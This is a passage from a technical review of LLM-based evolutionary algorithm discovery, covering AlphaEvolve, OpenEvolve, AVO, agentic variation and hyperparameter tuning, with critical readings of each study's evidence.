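Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the system with FunSearch on these points:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Model samples | A million or more | Thousands can be enough |
| Models | Small ones; larger ones gave no benefit | The strongest available ones help |
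| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, scores, background material and feedback |
| Evaluation of one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

The user supplies a complete starting program and an evaluator. Comment lines mark the parts of the program that may change, and the rest is the skeleton. Several marked parts can change together, which matters when a change in one part helps only after another part changes.

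To produce a candidate, AlphaEvolve takes a parent program and a few others as inspiration from its database, and includes their code and scores in the prompt. The user can add instructions, equations or a research paper, and can write alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, from which AlphaEvolve picks at random. The model can also propose its own instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database. Varying the wording is a sensible precaution, because wording strongly affected the variety of programs in the experiments of Gurkan and colleagues.

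The model replies with a diff, a list of edits to the parent. Each edit quotes the exact code to be replaced and gives the new code. In Novikov and colleagues' example, the parent is a program that trains an image classifier. One edit enlarges the network from three blocks of layers to six, and another changes the method that adjusts its weights. The rest of the file stays the same, so the model does not have to reproduce hundreds of lines to change ten. For very short programs, the software can have the model rewrite all the code instead.

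AlphaEvolve divides these requests between two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash responds quickly and so produces more candidates, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produces a better one.

AlphaEvolve evaluates programs in stages of increasing difficulty, which Novikov and colleagues call a cascade. A new program first runs on a small test and moves on to harder ones only if it does well enough. If the small test uses 1% of the compute of a full evaluation and 90% of candidates fail it, the average candidate uses 11%. Such savings and the smaller number of candidates make it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single program. The evaluator can also call a language model to grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity.

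Novikov and colleagues found that having the evaluator return several scores, and optimising for all of them, often improved the result even when they cared about only one. They suspect that programs which do well on different scores have different structures, which makes the prompts more varied. Extra scores can also reveal progress that doesn't change the main score. In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the main score is the number of multiplications, a whole number that rarely changes. The evaluator therefore ran each program from many random starting points and also recorded the share that reached the lowest number. A program can improve that share long before it reduces the number of multiplications. Starting from a standard numerical method, AlphaEvolve reached one of its best programs for this task after 15 mutations, which changed the optimiser, the starting values,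 the error measure and the ranges of the settings.

The database combines islands with MAP-Elites. The software describes each program by a few features, such as its length, and divides the range of each feature into bins. The bins form a grid, and the software keeps only the best program in each cell. A long program with a mediocre score can survive if no other program in its cell scores higher. FunSearch's clusters serve the same purpose but group programs by their scores.

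For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a search procedure, whereas FunSearch evolved a rule that builds the object directly. Each candidate program runs for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, starting from the best object found so far. Early programs are good at large improvements and later ones at fine adjustments. The last program might not reach the final object if it started from scratch, so the result is the object itself, with less information about how to construct it. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits problems with highly symmetric solutions and that search procedures suit the rest.

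### Evidence for AlphaEvolve's parts

Novikov and colleagues tested the parts by removing them one at a time. They used the matrix multiplication task and the kissing number problem, which concerns how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. They made five reduced versions:

- The version without evolution always shows the model the starting program.
- The version without context leaves out the background material about the problem.
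- The version without meta-prompts does not evolve its own instructions.
- The version without full-file evolution may change only the error measure.
- The last version uses a single small model.

All five reduced versions ran on matrix multiplication, and the first two also ran on the kissing number problem. Each did worse than the full system at the same share of the computing budget. Novikov and colleagues averaged three runs per setting and published the results as curves, without numbers for the size of each effect.

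These ablations are reasonable evidence that each part helped on these two tasks, both of which the full system had handled well, but they are not enough to rank the parts. Removing one part at a time also does not test whether a stronger model would make some of the other parts unnecessary, and models have improved a great deal since Gemini 2.0.

### OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve

Novikov and colleagues say only that MAP-Elites and islands inspired AlphaEvolve's database, so anyone who rebuilds the system has to choose the details. OpenEvolve, the best-known open version, reproduces the overall design: islands, a MAP-Elites grid, a parent with inspiration programs in the prompt, edits as diffs and evaluation in stages. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) lists settings from OpenEvolve's official configuration, which has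 five islands and draws a parent from the top fifth of the programs 70% of the time and from the rest otherwise. After every 50 programs, OpenEvolve copies the best tenth of each island to the neighbouring islands. FunSearch instead wipes out its weaker islands and restarts them.

These settings matter in short searches. In the *AgenticEvolve* experiments, OpenEvolve ran for only 180 steps, and the researchers had to shorten the interval between exchanges for the islands to have any effect. In the comparisons below, OpenEvolve used one model at a time, so they do not test AlphaEvolve's mix of fast and strong models.

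CodeEvolve, another open system, is closer to AlphaEvolve in this respect because it divides its requests among several models with different weights. It also evolves its prompts, combines ideas from several programs and has a mode that keeps refining one line of descent. Its archive divides the feature space into irregular regions instead of a grid. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) report in *CodeEvolve* that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Under matched conditions, it beat OpenEvolve and a third open system, ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is weaker because it sets new runs against published records. On two circle-packing problems, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's scores with an open model of 30 billion parameters, at about a tenth of the cost of a mix of leading commercial models.

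### A coding agent as the variation step

In all the systems described so far, a candidate program with a small error is lost, and the error is reported to the model only in a later query, if at all. If a program works but is slow, its score reflects the slowness but doesn't show which parts of the code take the most time.

The chip maker NVIDIA addressed this with AVO, short for agentic variation operators. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, write the usual way of making a new program as

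new program = Generate(Sample(population))

where the search software samples the parents and the model only generates. AVO merges the two steps into one agent session:

new program = Agent(population, knowledge base, evaluator)

The agent decides which earlier programs to read, which documents to consult, what to change and when to run the evaluator. If a test fails, it looks for the cause and tries again. It submits a version only if the output is correct and the program runs at least as fast as the best version so far.

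Chen and colleagues used AVO on attention kernels. Attention is the central operation in today's language models, and a kernel is a program that runs directly on a graphics chip. Engineers had spent months on the two strongest kernels for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the company's cuDNN and the open-source FlashAttention-4. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had the chip's documentation and the source code of FlashAttention-4 in its knowledge base. The evaluator measured each kernel's speed and compared its output with a reference, and a wrong output scored zero.

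The agent can profile a kernel and use the result to revise it, which a model cannot do in a single reply. In one case, the chip had 2,048 registers (small, very fast storage slots) shared by 16 groups of threads. The kernel gave 192 registers to each of the eight groups that did one job, 80 to each of four others and 48 to each of the last four. The agent ran a profiler and found that the groups with 80 were running out and moving values to slower memory, while those with 192 had plenty to spare. It changed the allocations to 184, 88 and 56, keeping the total at 2,048. The kernel became 2.1% faster on one of the two types of attention and stayed about the same on the other.

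Over seven days, the agent tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. On causal attention, the type language models use to generate text, the final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. On non-causal attention, it was faster only on long inputs.

AVO still needs some outside control. A separate mechanism detects periods without progress, reviews the whole history and suggests new directions. Chen and colleagues removed it on two smaller kernel tasks with 24 hours each. The best kernel's runtime rose from 18.4 to 34.6 microseconds on one task and from 327 to 484 on the other. Without supervision, the agent would fix one compilation error only to expose another, or alternate between fast but incorrect kernels and correct but slow ones. Removing the knowledge base had a much smaller effect, raising the runtimes to 18.8 and 374 microseconds.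 Each condition has only one figure, so chance may explain some of these differences, but it is unlikely to explain the near doubling.

Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and K-Search, a search system designed for kernels. Each had about 11 hours per task on one chip. AVO beat K-Search, the strongest of the three, by 22% to 39% on three tasks. They attribute the difference to the agent itself, but the comparison does not fully establish this, because AVO also had its knowledge base and supervisor, and the systems may have spent different amounts on the model in the same time. On one of the three tasks, AVO's kernel was faster than an expert's on only 10.5% of the test workloads.

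### What the agent's own experiments add

*AgenticEvolve* isolates the effect of letting an agent run code. Its system has three islands, each with an agent that keeps one conversation throughout the search. Between submissions, an agent can write and run up to ten scripts. A control version has the same conversation, editing tools, archive and exchange between islands, but its agents cannot run scripts. Both versions submitted 90 candidates per run, while OpenEvolve evaluated up to 180.

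On online bin packing, with items of size 20 to 100 and bins of 150, the researchers tested the final rules on instances from the OR-Library benchmark. The table gives the average excess of bins over a theoretical minimum in five runs:

| Model | Agent with experiments | Agent without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.1% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
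| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.1% | 5.3% | 5.5% |

On these instances, best fit uses 5.8% extra bins and FunSearch's rule uses 5.3%. The agent without experiments did no better than OpenEvolve on this task or on a second one, scheduling jobs on ten machines. A long memory and editing tools made no measurable difference until the agent could also run experiments.

One of the agents arrived at a good rule as follows. It generated 400 sequences from the distribution in the task description, ran best fit on them and looked at the space left in each bin at the end. Bins with less than 20 units left, which no item can fill, accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free will waste in the end. Below 20, U(L) is simply L. Well above 20 it is between 7 and 11, because another item will probably arrive to fill the gap. Placing an item of size s changes the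 expected waste from U(L) to U(L − s), so the rule chooses the bin with the highest value of

U(L) − U(L − s)

If U is 9 for large gaps and the item has size 60, a bin with 62 units free scores 9 − 2 = 7, a bin with 100 free scores 0, and a bin with 75 free scores 9 − 15 = −6. The rule uses the same strategy as the FunSearch and EoH rules, but here the agent derived it from a measurement. The agent then tuned the values of U on its own sequences before its first submission, which reduced the excess on the hidden test set from 6.55% to 5.39%.

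The agent's scripts do not count as evaluations, so comparing methods by number of evaluations favors the agent. The scripts were also easy to run, because the task description gave the distribution of items and a bin packing run takes little time. If each test required training a neural network for an hour, the agent's experiments would use substantial compute, much as the search's evaluations do. The experiments also made each run cost several times as much as a run of the control version. At equal spending, the agent still beat OpenEvolve with two of the three models and roughly matched it with GLM.

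### Many candidates or more work on each

Ishibashi and colleagues asked how a search should spend a fixed number of tokens. Their system, Vesper, starts a fresh coding agent for every candidate and keeps the resulting programs in islands. The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each search had 40 million tokens, and each setting had two runs, of which the table gives the better one:

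| System and model | Candidates | Tokens per candidate | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper, GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | 89,600 | 2.63599 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.54142 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 110 | 369,600 | 2.63586 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | 2.48092 |

AlphaEvolve scored 2.6358 on this problem, and the best previous human result was 2.6340. Vesper passed OpenEvolve's final score after about 5 million tokens. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that reasoning more deeply about each candidate helps more than generating more candidates.

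The gap between the two systems is large and appears with both models, but its cause is less certain. A Vesper agent runs evaluations and corrects its code within a session, so 452 submissions may represent a much larger number of programs tried. The experiment therefore compares an agent that can test its work with a model that cannot, and we can learn little from it about how long a model should think. Among the Vesper settings, those that used more tokens per candidate did not score better. The settings with 54,200, 89,600 and 118,800 tokens per candidate tied for the highest score, which suggests that they had all reached the limit of an easy benchmark.

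Ishibashi and colleagues also gave OpenEvolve enough tokens to match Vesper's cost of about $390. It produced 4,239 programs and reached only 2.502. But this run used the general-purpose GPT-5.2, and OpenEvolve had already done worse with that model than with the Codex version, so the two runs differed in model as well as system. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* also objects that the study used only one task and that both sides of every comparison used evolution. The study cannot show whether either system beats a set of independent attempts.

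### Coding agents on established solvers

In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by asking whether agents can improve programs that experts have refined for years. They gave the agents the flow shop and travelling salesman problems described earlier, and three industrial problems from the ROADEF/EURO Challenge, a competition: cutting glass, scheduling maintenance on a power grid and loading trucks. The agents were Codex with GPT-6 Astra, Kimi-code with Kimi K3, Zcode with GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

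In the first part, each agent received a working solver and could change any of it. Lv and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve on four of the problems, using the same DeepSeek model that one of the agents used. They then froze the programs and tested them on new instances. The table's figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Problem and measure | Supplied solver | OpenEvolve, DeepSeek | Agent, DeepSeek | Best agent |
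|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow shop, excess over best known | 2.05 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.45 |
| Travelling salesman, excess over best known | 2.24 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Glass cutting, share of glass wasted | 5.34 | 5.34 | 5.30 | 5.19 |
| Grid maintenance, excess over contest's best | 3.20 | 2.66 | 2.41 | 2.33 |
| Truck loading, excess over contest's best | 0.42 | not run | 0.21 | −0.29 |

With the same model, the agent beat OpenEvolve on three problems and lost to it on flow shop scheduling. On glass cutting, OpenEvolve failed to improve on its starting program in 50 evaluations. Results often differed more between models than between the two methods. ReEvo, which could change only one human-chosen component, reached 1.94 on flow shop scheduling, well behind both.

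The agents' gains on the travelling salesman problem can be matched by changing one number in the supplied solver, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of 300 tours. Reducing the population to 100 cut the excess to 0.0143%, slightly better than the best agent's 0.0144%. All four agents kept the solver's central method for combining tours. They all beat the 100-tour version on the training instances, but none did on the larger test instances. Codex had the best training result of the four but the worst test result, mostly because of two very large instances.

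In the second part, three of the agents had to write a solver from the problem description alone. Their flow shop programs beat the supplied solver and every improved version of it. Two of them had an average excess of about −0.45%, so on average they beat the best known schedules. For this problem, a weak starting program may have held the agents back. But on glass cutting, their programs wasted between 19% and 27% of the glass, compared with 5% for the expert solver. On truck loading, the costs of the agents' plans were more than 20% above the reference, though the plans were always valid, while the expert solver produced valid plans in only 271 of 315 runs. On the travelling salesman problem, the best of the agents' programs had an excess of 0.40%, almost thirty times that of the expert solver with 100 tours. On grid maintenance, two agents beat the supplied solver and one did worse.

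This study has the strongest reference solvers of the group, and its test instances were hidden from the agents. Its main weakness is that each figure comes from one development attempt. The repeated runs show how much a finished program's results vary, but not how much the agent's results would vary if it started again. Lv and colleagues also note that the same number of evaluations can take different amounts of time, model use and computing. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can improve expert solvers, but weaker evidence about which agent or method is best.

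### Does the agent need a scientific method?

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that had to write down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction in each iteration, then change the code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. When it stopped making progress, a second agent suggested a different way to look at the problem. The task was to find motifs, short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind. The score is the probability that a program ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy. On 132 datasets, the resulting program scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast.

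Smith then tested whether the method was responsible for the results, using a design he registered in advance. He compared ten versions of the agent with different parts removed or changed, running each version ten times for 15 iterations with the same model, GLM-4.7. The baseline was to start a fresh agent 15 times and keep the best program. Smith calculated from about 200 independent attempts that this baseline would score 0.846 on average.

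The full version scored 0.794 and used 111 million tokens per run, compared with about 15 million for the 15 attempts. Seven of the ten versions did not beat independent attempts that used a plain prompt. A minimal version that received only the problem, the evaluator, a starting program and its own last attempt was clearly the best, at 0.890. Its advantage disappeared on 53 real datasets that the agents had not trained on, where the best program from the full version scored 0.877, the best independent attempt 0.876 and the best from the minimal version 0.874.

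Smith infers that automated research consists of sampling, selection and recombination, and that the designers of evolutionary systems were right to rely on these. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because none of the ten versions is an evolutionary search. It also covers only one task and one model. With ten runs per version, Smith could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more between versions, so the effects of most individual parts remain unknown. The comparison with independent attempts is much more precise.

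Each independent attempt in this study is a full agent session of about a million tokens, so the result fits with the one in *AgenticEvolve*. Agents gain from testing code within a session, but there is little sign that they gain from written notes about earlier sessions. Ishibashi and colleagues saw the same with Vesper, where access to a database of all earlier attempts used up tokens without a clear benefit.

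### The cost in parallelism

A loop of single queries is easy to spread over many machines because each query needs only a few programs from the database. AlphaEvolve runs its model calls and evaluations at the same time, and Novikov and colleagues designed it to test as many ideas as possible within a budget, even if each idea takes longer. A chain of 15 mutations still needs 15 successive rounds, so they also split slow evaluations across machines.

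An agent makes each round longer because each action waits for the result of the previous one. Vesper's 452 candidates took about 64 hours of agent time, or around 8.5 minutes each. Ishibashi and colleagues ran four agents in parallel and finished in 17 hours, giving each agent a separate working copy of the files so that they wouldn't overwrite each other's changes. Across their settings, four agents were 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as one. AVO's seven-day run had a single line of descent and produced a new version about every four hours. An agent that builds on its last attempt has to finish one iteration before it starts the next, whereas Smith's independent attempts could all have run at once.

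Agents can also share what they find. Chen and colleagues ran eight copies of AVO for 32 hours on three kernel tasks, first in isolation and then with an exchange of programs every four hours. The exchange produced kernels that took 4.0% to 12.6% less time than the best of the eight isolated runs. Chen and colleagues describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from one group of eight agents per task.

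## Which parts of the search suit the model?

A heuristic has a structure and some constants. EoH's best bin packing rule, for example, combines two terms, and its constants include 0.7 and 0.3. *TIDE* (2026) describes the design of such a program as two nested searches:

best score = max over l of [ max over p in P(l) of score(l, p) ]

Here l is the structure, p is the list of constants, and P(l) is the set of values the constants can take. The outer search compares different programs, and the inner search changes only a few numbers in a program whose form stays fixed.

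FunSearch, EoH and LLaMEA use the language model to search for both an algorithm's structure and its constants. Some newer systems use the model only for the structure and a numerical tuner for the constants. In these systems, people supply the evaluator, the skeleton and the rules for what a candidate may contain. Researchers have tested each part of this division, though often with only three or five runs.

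### Structure

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested whether FunSearch needs a language model by replacing the model with hand-written random mutations. The task was to find the complete symmetric admissible set of 3,003 vectors, each with 15 coordinates, 10 of them non-zero. Each mutation inserted a new variable at a random place in the program and set it to the result of a random operation, such as a product or a logarithm. It also deleted each existing operation with 10% probability, and sometimes swapped an operation or one of its inputs for another.

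With Codey, FunSearch's usual model, two of five runs found the complete set within about 2.5 million programs. With StarCoder, an open model of 15 billion parameters, no run found it, but the runs still improved on the previous bound for the capacity C. With random mutations, every run stayed at least 240 vectors short of the complete set after more than 50 million programs.

The plateau in the random version's scores is more informative than the size of the gap. Random mutations take almost no compute to generate, so if the scores had still been rising, a longer run might have made up for the missing model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also helped the random version by adjusting its operations to try to make FunSearch's best programs reachable, and they kept finding cases they had to add by hand. The experiment covers only one problem, and a more developed genetic programming system might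 do better. The random version still did better than they had expected, which they attributed to the skeleton and the evolutionary loop.

The programs that FunSearch finds also tend to be regular. On the smaller problem, with 12 coordinates, FunSearch found three complete admissible sets, and all three were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are. Romera-Paredes and colleagues see this as a tendency to exploit symmetry. The model may not be the only cause, because FunSearch favours short programs, and a short program that treats several groups of coordinates alike produces symmetric output.

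The skeleton supplies structure that the model would otherwise have to find. In another test, on the 15-coordinate problem, the model had to write a program that outputs all the candidate vectors in order, instead of a function that gives each vector a priority. The step that goes through the list and adds every allowed vector stayed the same. None of five runs found the complete set, compared with two of five for the normal version.

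These counts are weak evidence on their own. If the two versions were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from the normal version 22% of the time. The average size of the sets is better evidence. Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed four parts one at a time, and removing the skeleton or the evolution of prompts made the most difference. One likely reason the skeleton matters is that any priority function, however crude, puts all the vectors in some order, while a program that writes out the list has more ways to go wrong.

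Later models can write much longer programs, so a skeleton probably helps less than it used to, but it still helps. In Lv and colleagues' study, coding agents that had no existing solver to start from did well on flow shop scheduling but badly on glass cutting.

### What the model takes from its prompt

The model's proposals depend heavily on the code in its prompt. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, measured this by tracing each token of the generated code back through the network and giving every prompt token a share of the credit. They used six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and prompts like LLaMEA's.

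In all six models, either the parent's code or the one-sentence instruction to refine it or write something new received the most credit per token. The parent's score received the least, between about a twelfth and a third as much per token as the parent's code. The score therefore seems to guide this kind of search mainly through the software's choice of parents. This method shows which tokens shaped the output but not whether they improved it, and larger models may use the score differently.

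Huang and colleagues then used strong existing algorithms as examples. Their system, BAG, works like the simplest version of LLaMEA, with one parent that is always the best algorithm so far. It starts from one of five established algorithms instead of a random search, and every tenth proposal refines one of the five. They used three small commercial models to compare BAG with six other systems, including EoH, LLaMEA, ReEvo and ShinkaEvolve, on 23 problems with binary variables and the 24 BBOB functions. Each system could make 100 proposals per problem.

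BAG had the best average rank in five of the six combinations of model and problem set. On BBOB, its average score was 22% to 23% above the strongest competitor's with two of the models and about 1% below LLaMEA's with the third. The search did worse when it used the established algorithms only at the start, and also when every proposal refined one of them. It did much worse without the best examples in the set.

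The result is better evidence for the value of good examples than for BAG's search, because the competing systems started from a random search. For the binary problems, Huang and colleagues even chose the five algorithms separately for each problem, using published rankings on that problem. The gains on BBOB are more convincing because they used the same five algorithms throughout, including CMA-ES and differential evolution.

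The examples in the prompt also determine where the search goes. In one BBOB run, the 41st proposal refined an established algorithm and had little in common with the 40 before it, but the proposals after it resembled it closely. The model thus works much like a local search around the code in its prompt. This helps if someone knows a good starting point, but it limits the search if the best algorithm looks like none of the examples.

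Most of the steps in such a local search make the program worse. In the bachelor's thesis *Prompting strategies for mutation and crossover operators in LLM based evolutionary algorithms*, Simonides (2026) took programs from finished LLaMEA runs, had a language model apply one instruction to each and compared the result with its parent. On a scale from 0 to 1, LLaMEA's standard request to refine the algorithm lowered the score by an average of 0.23 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.22 with Qwen3-Coder. A request to "refine and simplify" it changed the average by only +0.01 and −0.03, respectively. For parents that scored between 0.5 and 0.75, all ten instructions tested lowered the average with both models.

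A child that crashes counts as zero, which explains part of the loss. The search can still progress because it keeps the few improvements and discards the rest. The advantage of simplifying fits with *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kononova and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed LLaMEA and EoH runs and found that repeated prompting tends to make the code more complex, and that the added complexity sometimes hurts performance.

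### Constants

LLaMEA often spent its queries on changing numbers in a program that otherwise stayed the same. *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics* presents LLaMEA-HPO, which leaves this job to SMAC, an existing program for hyperparameter tuning. One step works like this:

1. The prompt tells the model that SMAC will optimise the program's parameters and asks for a configuration space along with the code. This is a list of the parameters with the values each can take, such as a real number between 0.1 and 1.5, an integer between 2 and 10, or a choice from several named options.
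2. The model writes the algorithm as a Python class that takes these parameters as inputs, together with the configuration space.
3. SMAC tries different settings on individual training instances. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses that model to choose promising settings, and compares them with the best ones found.
4. When SMAC has used up its budget, the evaluator scores the program on all training instances with the best settings.
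5. The next prompt contains the best program so far, its score and its tuned settings, and asks the model to refine or redesign the algorithm.

One of the resulting heuristics for the travelling salesman problem has seven tuned constants, including 0.4820 for the strength of a penalty on frequently used connections and 1.6157 for an extra penalty on the most used ones. A model could try to find such values itself, but each attempt would take a query. The model still sets the ranges that SMAC searches, and SMAC cannot find a good value outside them.

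The researchers tested LLaMEA-HPO on five-dimensional BBOB problems, the travelling salesman problem and online bin packing. The EoH figures in the table also come from runs with GPT-4o.

| Problem | SMAC's budget per program | Full evaluations per query | LLaMEA-HPO | Search without a tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBOB | 2,000 runs on single instances | 9.25 | Better after 20 queries | EoH, 1,800 queries |
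| Travelling salesman | 256 runs | 5 | About equal after 20 queries | EoH, 2,000 queries |
| Bin packing | 40 runs | 10 | Worse after 100 queries | EoH, 2,000 queries; LLaMEA, 1,000 queries |

On BBOB, LLaMEA-HPO also needed fewer full evaluations than EoH, about 185 for 20 queries compared with 900 for 1,800 queries. But EoH was not designed to write complete algorithms, so some of the difference is not due to tuning. The plain version of LLaMEA in this comparison used GPT-4 Turbo, which cost five times as much as GPT-4o.

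A more direct test compares the same generated algorithms before and after tuning. Their AOCC scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.50 with the model's default values and from 0.45 to 0.52 after tuning, an average gain of about 0.2. On the AOCC's logarithmic scale, this gain means that tuning brought the algorithms about 100 times closer to the minimum, averaged over a run. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the prompt stated that SMAC would set the values, and the model may choose better defaults when it has to deliver a finished program.

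The narrower range after tuning matters for selection. If constants alone can move an algorithm's score from 0.25 to 0.45, a search without a tuner can easily discard a good structure because its constants were bad. LLaMEA-HPO tunes the constants, so it compares structures closer to their best performance.

The final algorithms differed much less in performance than in the number of queries used to find them. A tournament on BBOB compared the algorithms from three LLaMEA-HPO runs with EoH's best algorithm and ERADS, the best one from the original LLaMEA experiments. Two of the LLaMEA-HPO algorithms ranked above ERADS, and the third finished level with EoH's. The top algorithm had an expected score of only about 56% against the bottom one, counting a draw as half a win.

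On the travelling salesman problem, comparing LLaMEA-HPO's 20 queries with EoH's 2,000 overstates the difference, because EoH had almost converged long before the end. After 100 queries, two of EoH's three runs already had heuristics that were as good on standard test cases as those after 2,000, though the third run was clearly worse. A fair comparison is therefore 20 queries against about 100. On random sets of 100 cities, tours from LLaMEA-HPO's heuristics were 0.031% to 0.043% longer than optimal, compared with 0.024% to 0.029% for EoH's after 2,000 queries.

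On bin packing, LLaMEA-HPO was ahead for the first 100 queries. But those queries used 1,000 full evaluations, and with the same number of evaluations EoH and plain LLaMEA both found better rules. They had tried about ten times as many structures. A bin packing rule is one short formula, so trying a new formula may be more useful than finding better constants for an old one. Tuning did make the results more consistent, as plain LLaMEA's runs differed widely from each other and LLaMEA-HPO's did not.

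### When a tuner pays

The cost identity shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose that a search without a tuner makes one evaluation per query, and that a search with a tuner makes r evaluations per query but needs k times fewer queries to reach the same score. The search with the tuner is cheaper if

(c_q + r × c_e) / k < c_q + c_e

Writing ρ for c_e / c_q, the price of an evaluation relative to a query, this becomes

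k > (1 + r × ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The right-hand side is close to 1 when evaluations are almost free and close to r when they are expensive. Suppose r = 10 and a query costs 2.6 cents, as in the invented prices from the first section. If an evaluation takes 20 seconds on an ordinary processor, ρ is about 0.01, and the tuner pays for itself if it saves 9% of the queries. If an evaluation is an hour of neural network training that costs $2, ρ is about 77, and the tuner has to save 90% of the queries.

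When k is larger than r, the tuner lowers the total cost whatever the prices of queries and evaluations, because the search uses fewer of both. This was true of LLaMEA-HPO compared with EoH on BBOB. For bin packing, k cannot be calculated because LLaMEA-HPO did not reach the other systems' final scores within its budget.

The number r is also a choice. LLaMEA-HPO gives every program the same tuning budget, even unpromising ones. The researchers suggest adjusting the budget to the complexity of the algorithm. A search could also tune only the programs that do well with their default values, but it might then discard some programs that have a good structure and bad defaults.

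### Other ways to split the work

*A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (Gallego, 2026) generalises the idea. The model writes a sketch of a program with numerical gaps, and any suitable optimiser can fill them, such as a gradient-based method, CMA-ES or a random sampler. Gallego tested this on optimisation algorithms, control programs and statistical inference, and the combination did better than either the model or numerical optimisation alone.

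Google has used a similar split on its own software. *Magellan* (2026) describes a workflow in which AlphaEvolve rewrites parts of a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine code. Google's tuner, Vizier, is an optional part of the workflow. Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-PROPELLER*, used AlphaEvolve and Vizier to decide where to place blocks of machine code in memory. A processor runs faster if the blocks it executes one after another are close together. Existing tools mostly rearrange blocks within one function at a time, but the new system can also mix blocks from different functions.

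The prompt told the model to expose every numerical constant as a compiler option. For each new version, Vizier tried 100 combinations of these options, and AlphaEvolve received the best one with its score. The whole search took 2.7 days for 12 AlphaEvolve iterations and 1,200 Vizier trials, or about three minutes per trial. Because the gains were small, the evaluator ran each compiled program ten times on a machine set up to give steady timings.

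The model changed how the software orders the blocks, and Vizier changed three constants. One of them, the maximum length of a block sequence that the software will split, rose from 0 to 213. The resulting policy made the compiler Clang 1.6% faster than the best existing layout method did. The same policy also worked on two database programs but gave no gain on Google's search engine. For the search engine, Vizier chose quite different constants, including a splitting limit of 53, and the gain was 0.23%, which is still worthwhile at Google's scale.

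*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) divides the program itself between the model and people. The model writes three operators: one creates a starting solution, one improves a given solution, and one randomly perturbs a solution with a given strength. People write the fixed loop that combines them. The loop creates several starting solutions, improves each and keeps the best. It then repeatedly perturbs and improves that solution, accepting the result only if it is better. The perturbations start large and shrink, and then the cycle begins again. This is a known method called basin-hopping, and using it means the model doesn't have to design an overall search strategy.

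One test problem was to fit 11 regular hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Kravatskiy and colleagues compared their system with GigaEvo, an open system in the style of AlphaEvolve that asks for one complete program. Both used the same evolutionary software and time limits, with three runs each. The outer hexagon's average side length was 3.9261 with the three operators and 3.9309 with complete programs. This difference of 0.0048 is small, but AlphaEvolve improved on the best human packing by only 0.013. On a problem about functions convolved with themselves, where higher is better, the averages were 0.9494 and 0.9430. Three runs are few, and the second difference is only just significant.

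The operators also transferred better to larger packings. The program for 11 hexagons produced new record packings of 12, 15 and 16 without further evolution, while GigaEvo's best program produced overlapping hexagons when run with more than 11.

Kravatskiy and colleagues then asked Gemini 3 Pro to adjust only the constants and similar details of finished programs. For GigaEvo's program, the model increased the random noise to help the search escape poor solutions, and the hexagons overlapped. It should have reduced the noise. The edited version of the program with three operators reached 3.9270, worse than the unedited 3.9245. On a third problem, spreading points over a sphere, edits by Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the average improvement over the best known arrangements from 0.075% to 0.062%.

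Edits by a human expert led to new records on the hexagon problem for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons. However, the expert also replaced the numerical method inside one of the operators, so the comparison was not limited to constants.

In these tests the model had to choose the new values without running the program. This severe handicap may explain more of the failure than any general weakness with numbers. In *AgenticEvolve*, the agent that could test values on its own sequences improved its bin packing rule by tuning. An agent with access to a computer can also write a tuning loop or call an existing tuner. The case for a separate tuner is therefore strongest when the model writes each program in a single reply. With agents, the choice depends on resource use, since the agent's own tuning uses tokens as well as computing time.

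### Formulation

Mamatha Ananda and colleagues traced most of their gain on Clang to their own decision to let the search move blocks across function boundaries. When they forced each function's blocks back together in the final layout, the gain fell from 1.6% to about 0.3%. A separate search that could only rearrange blocks within functions reached about 0.6%.

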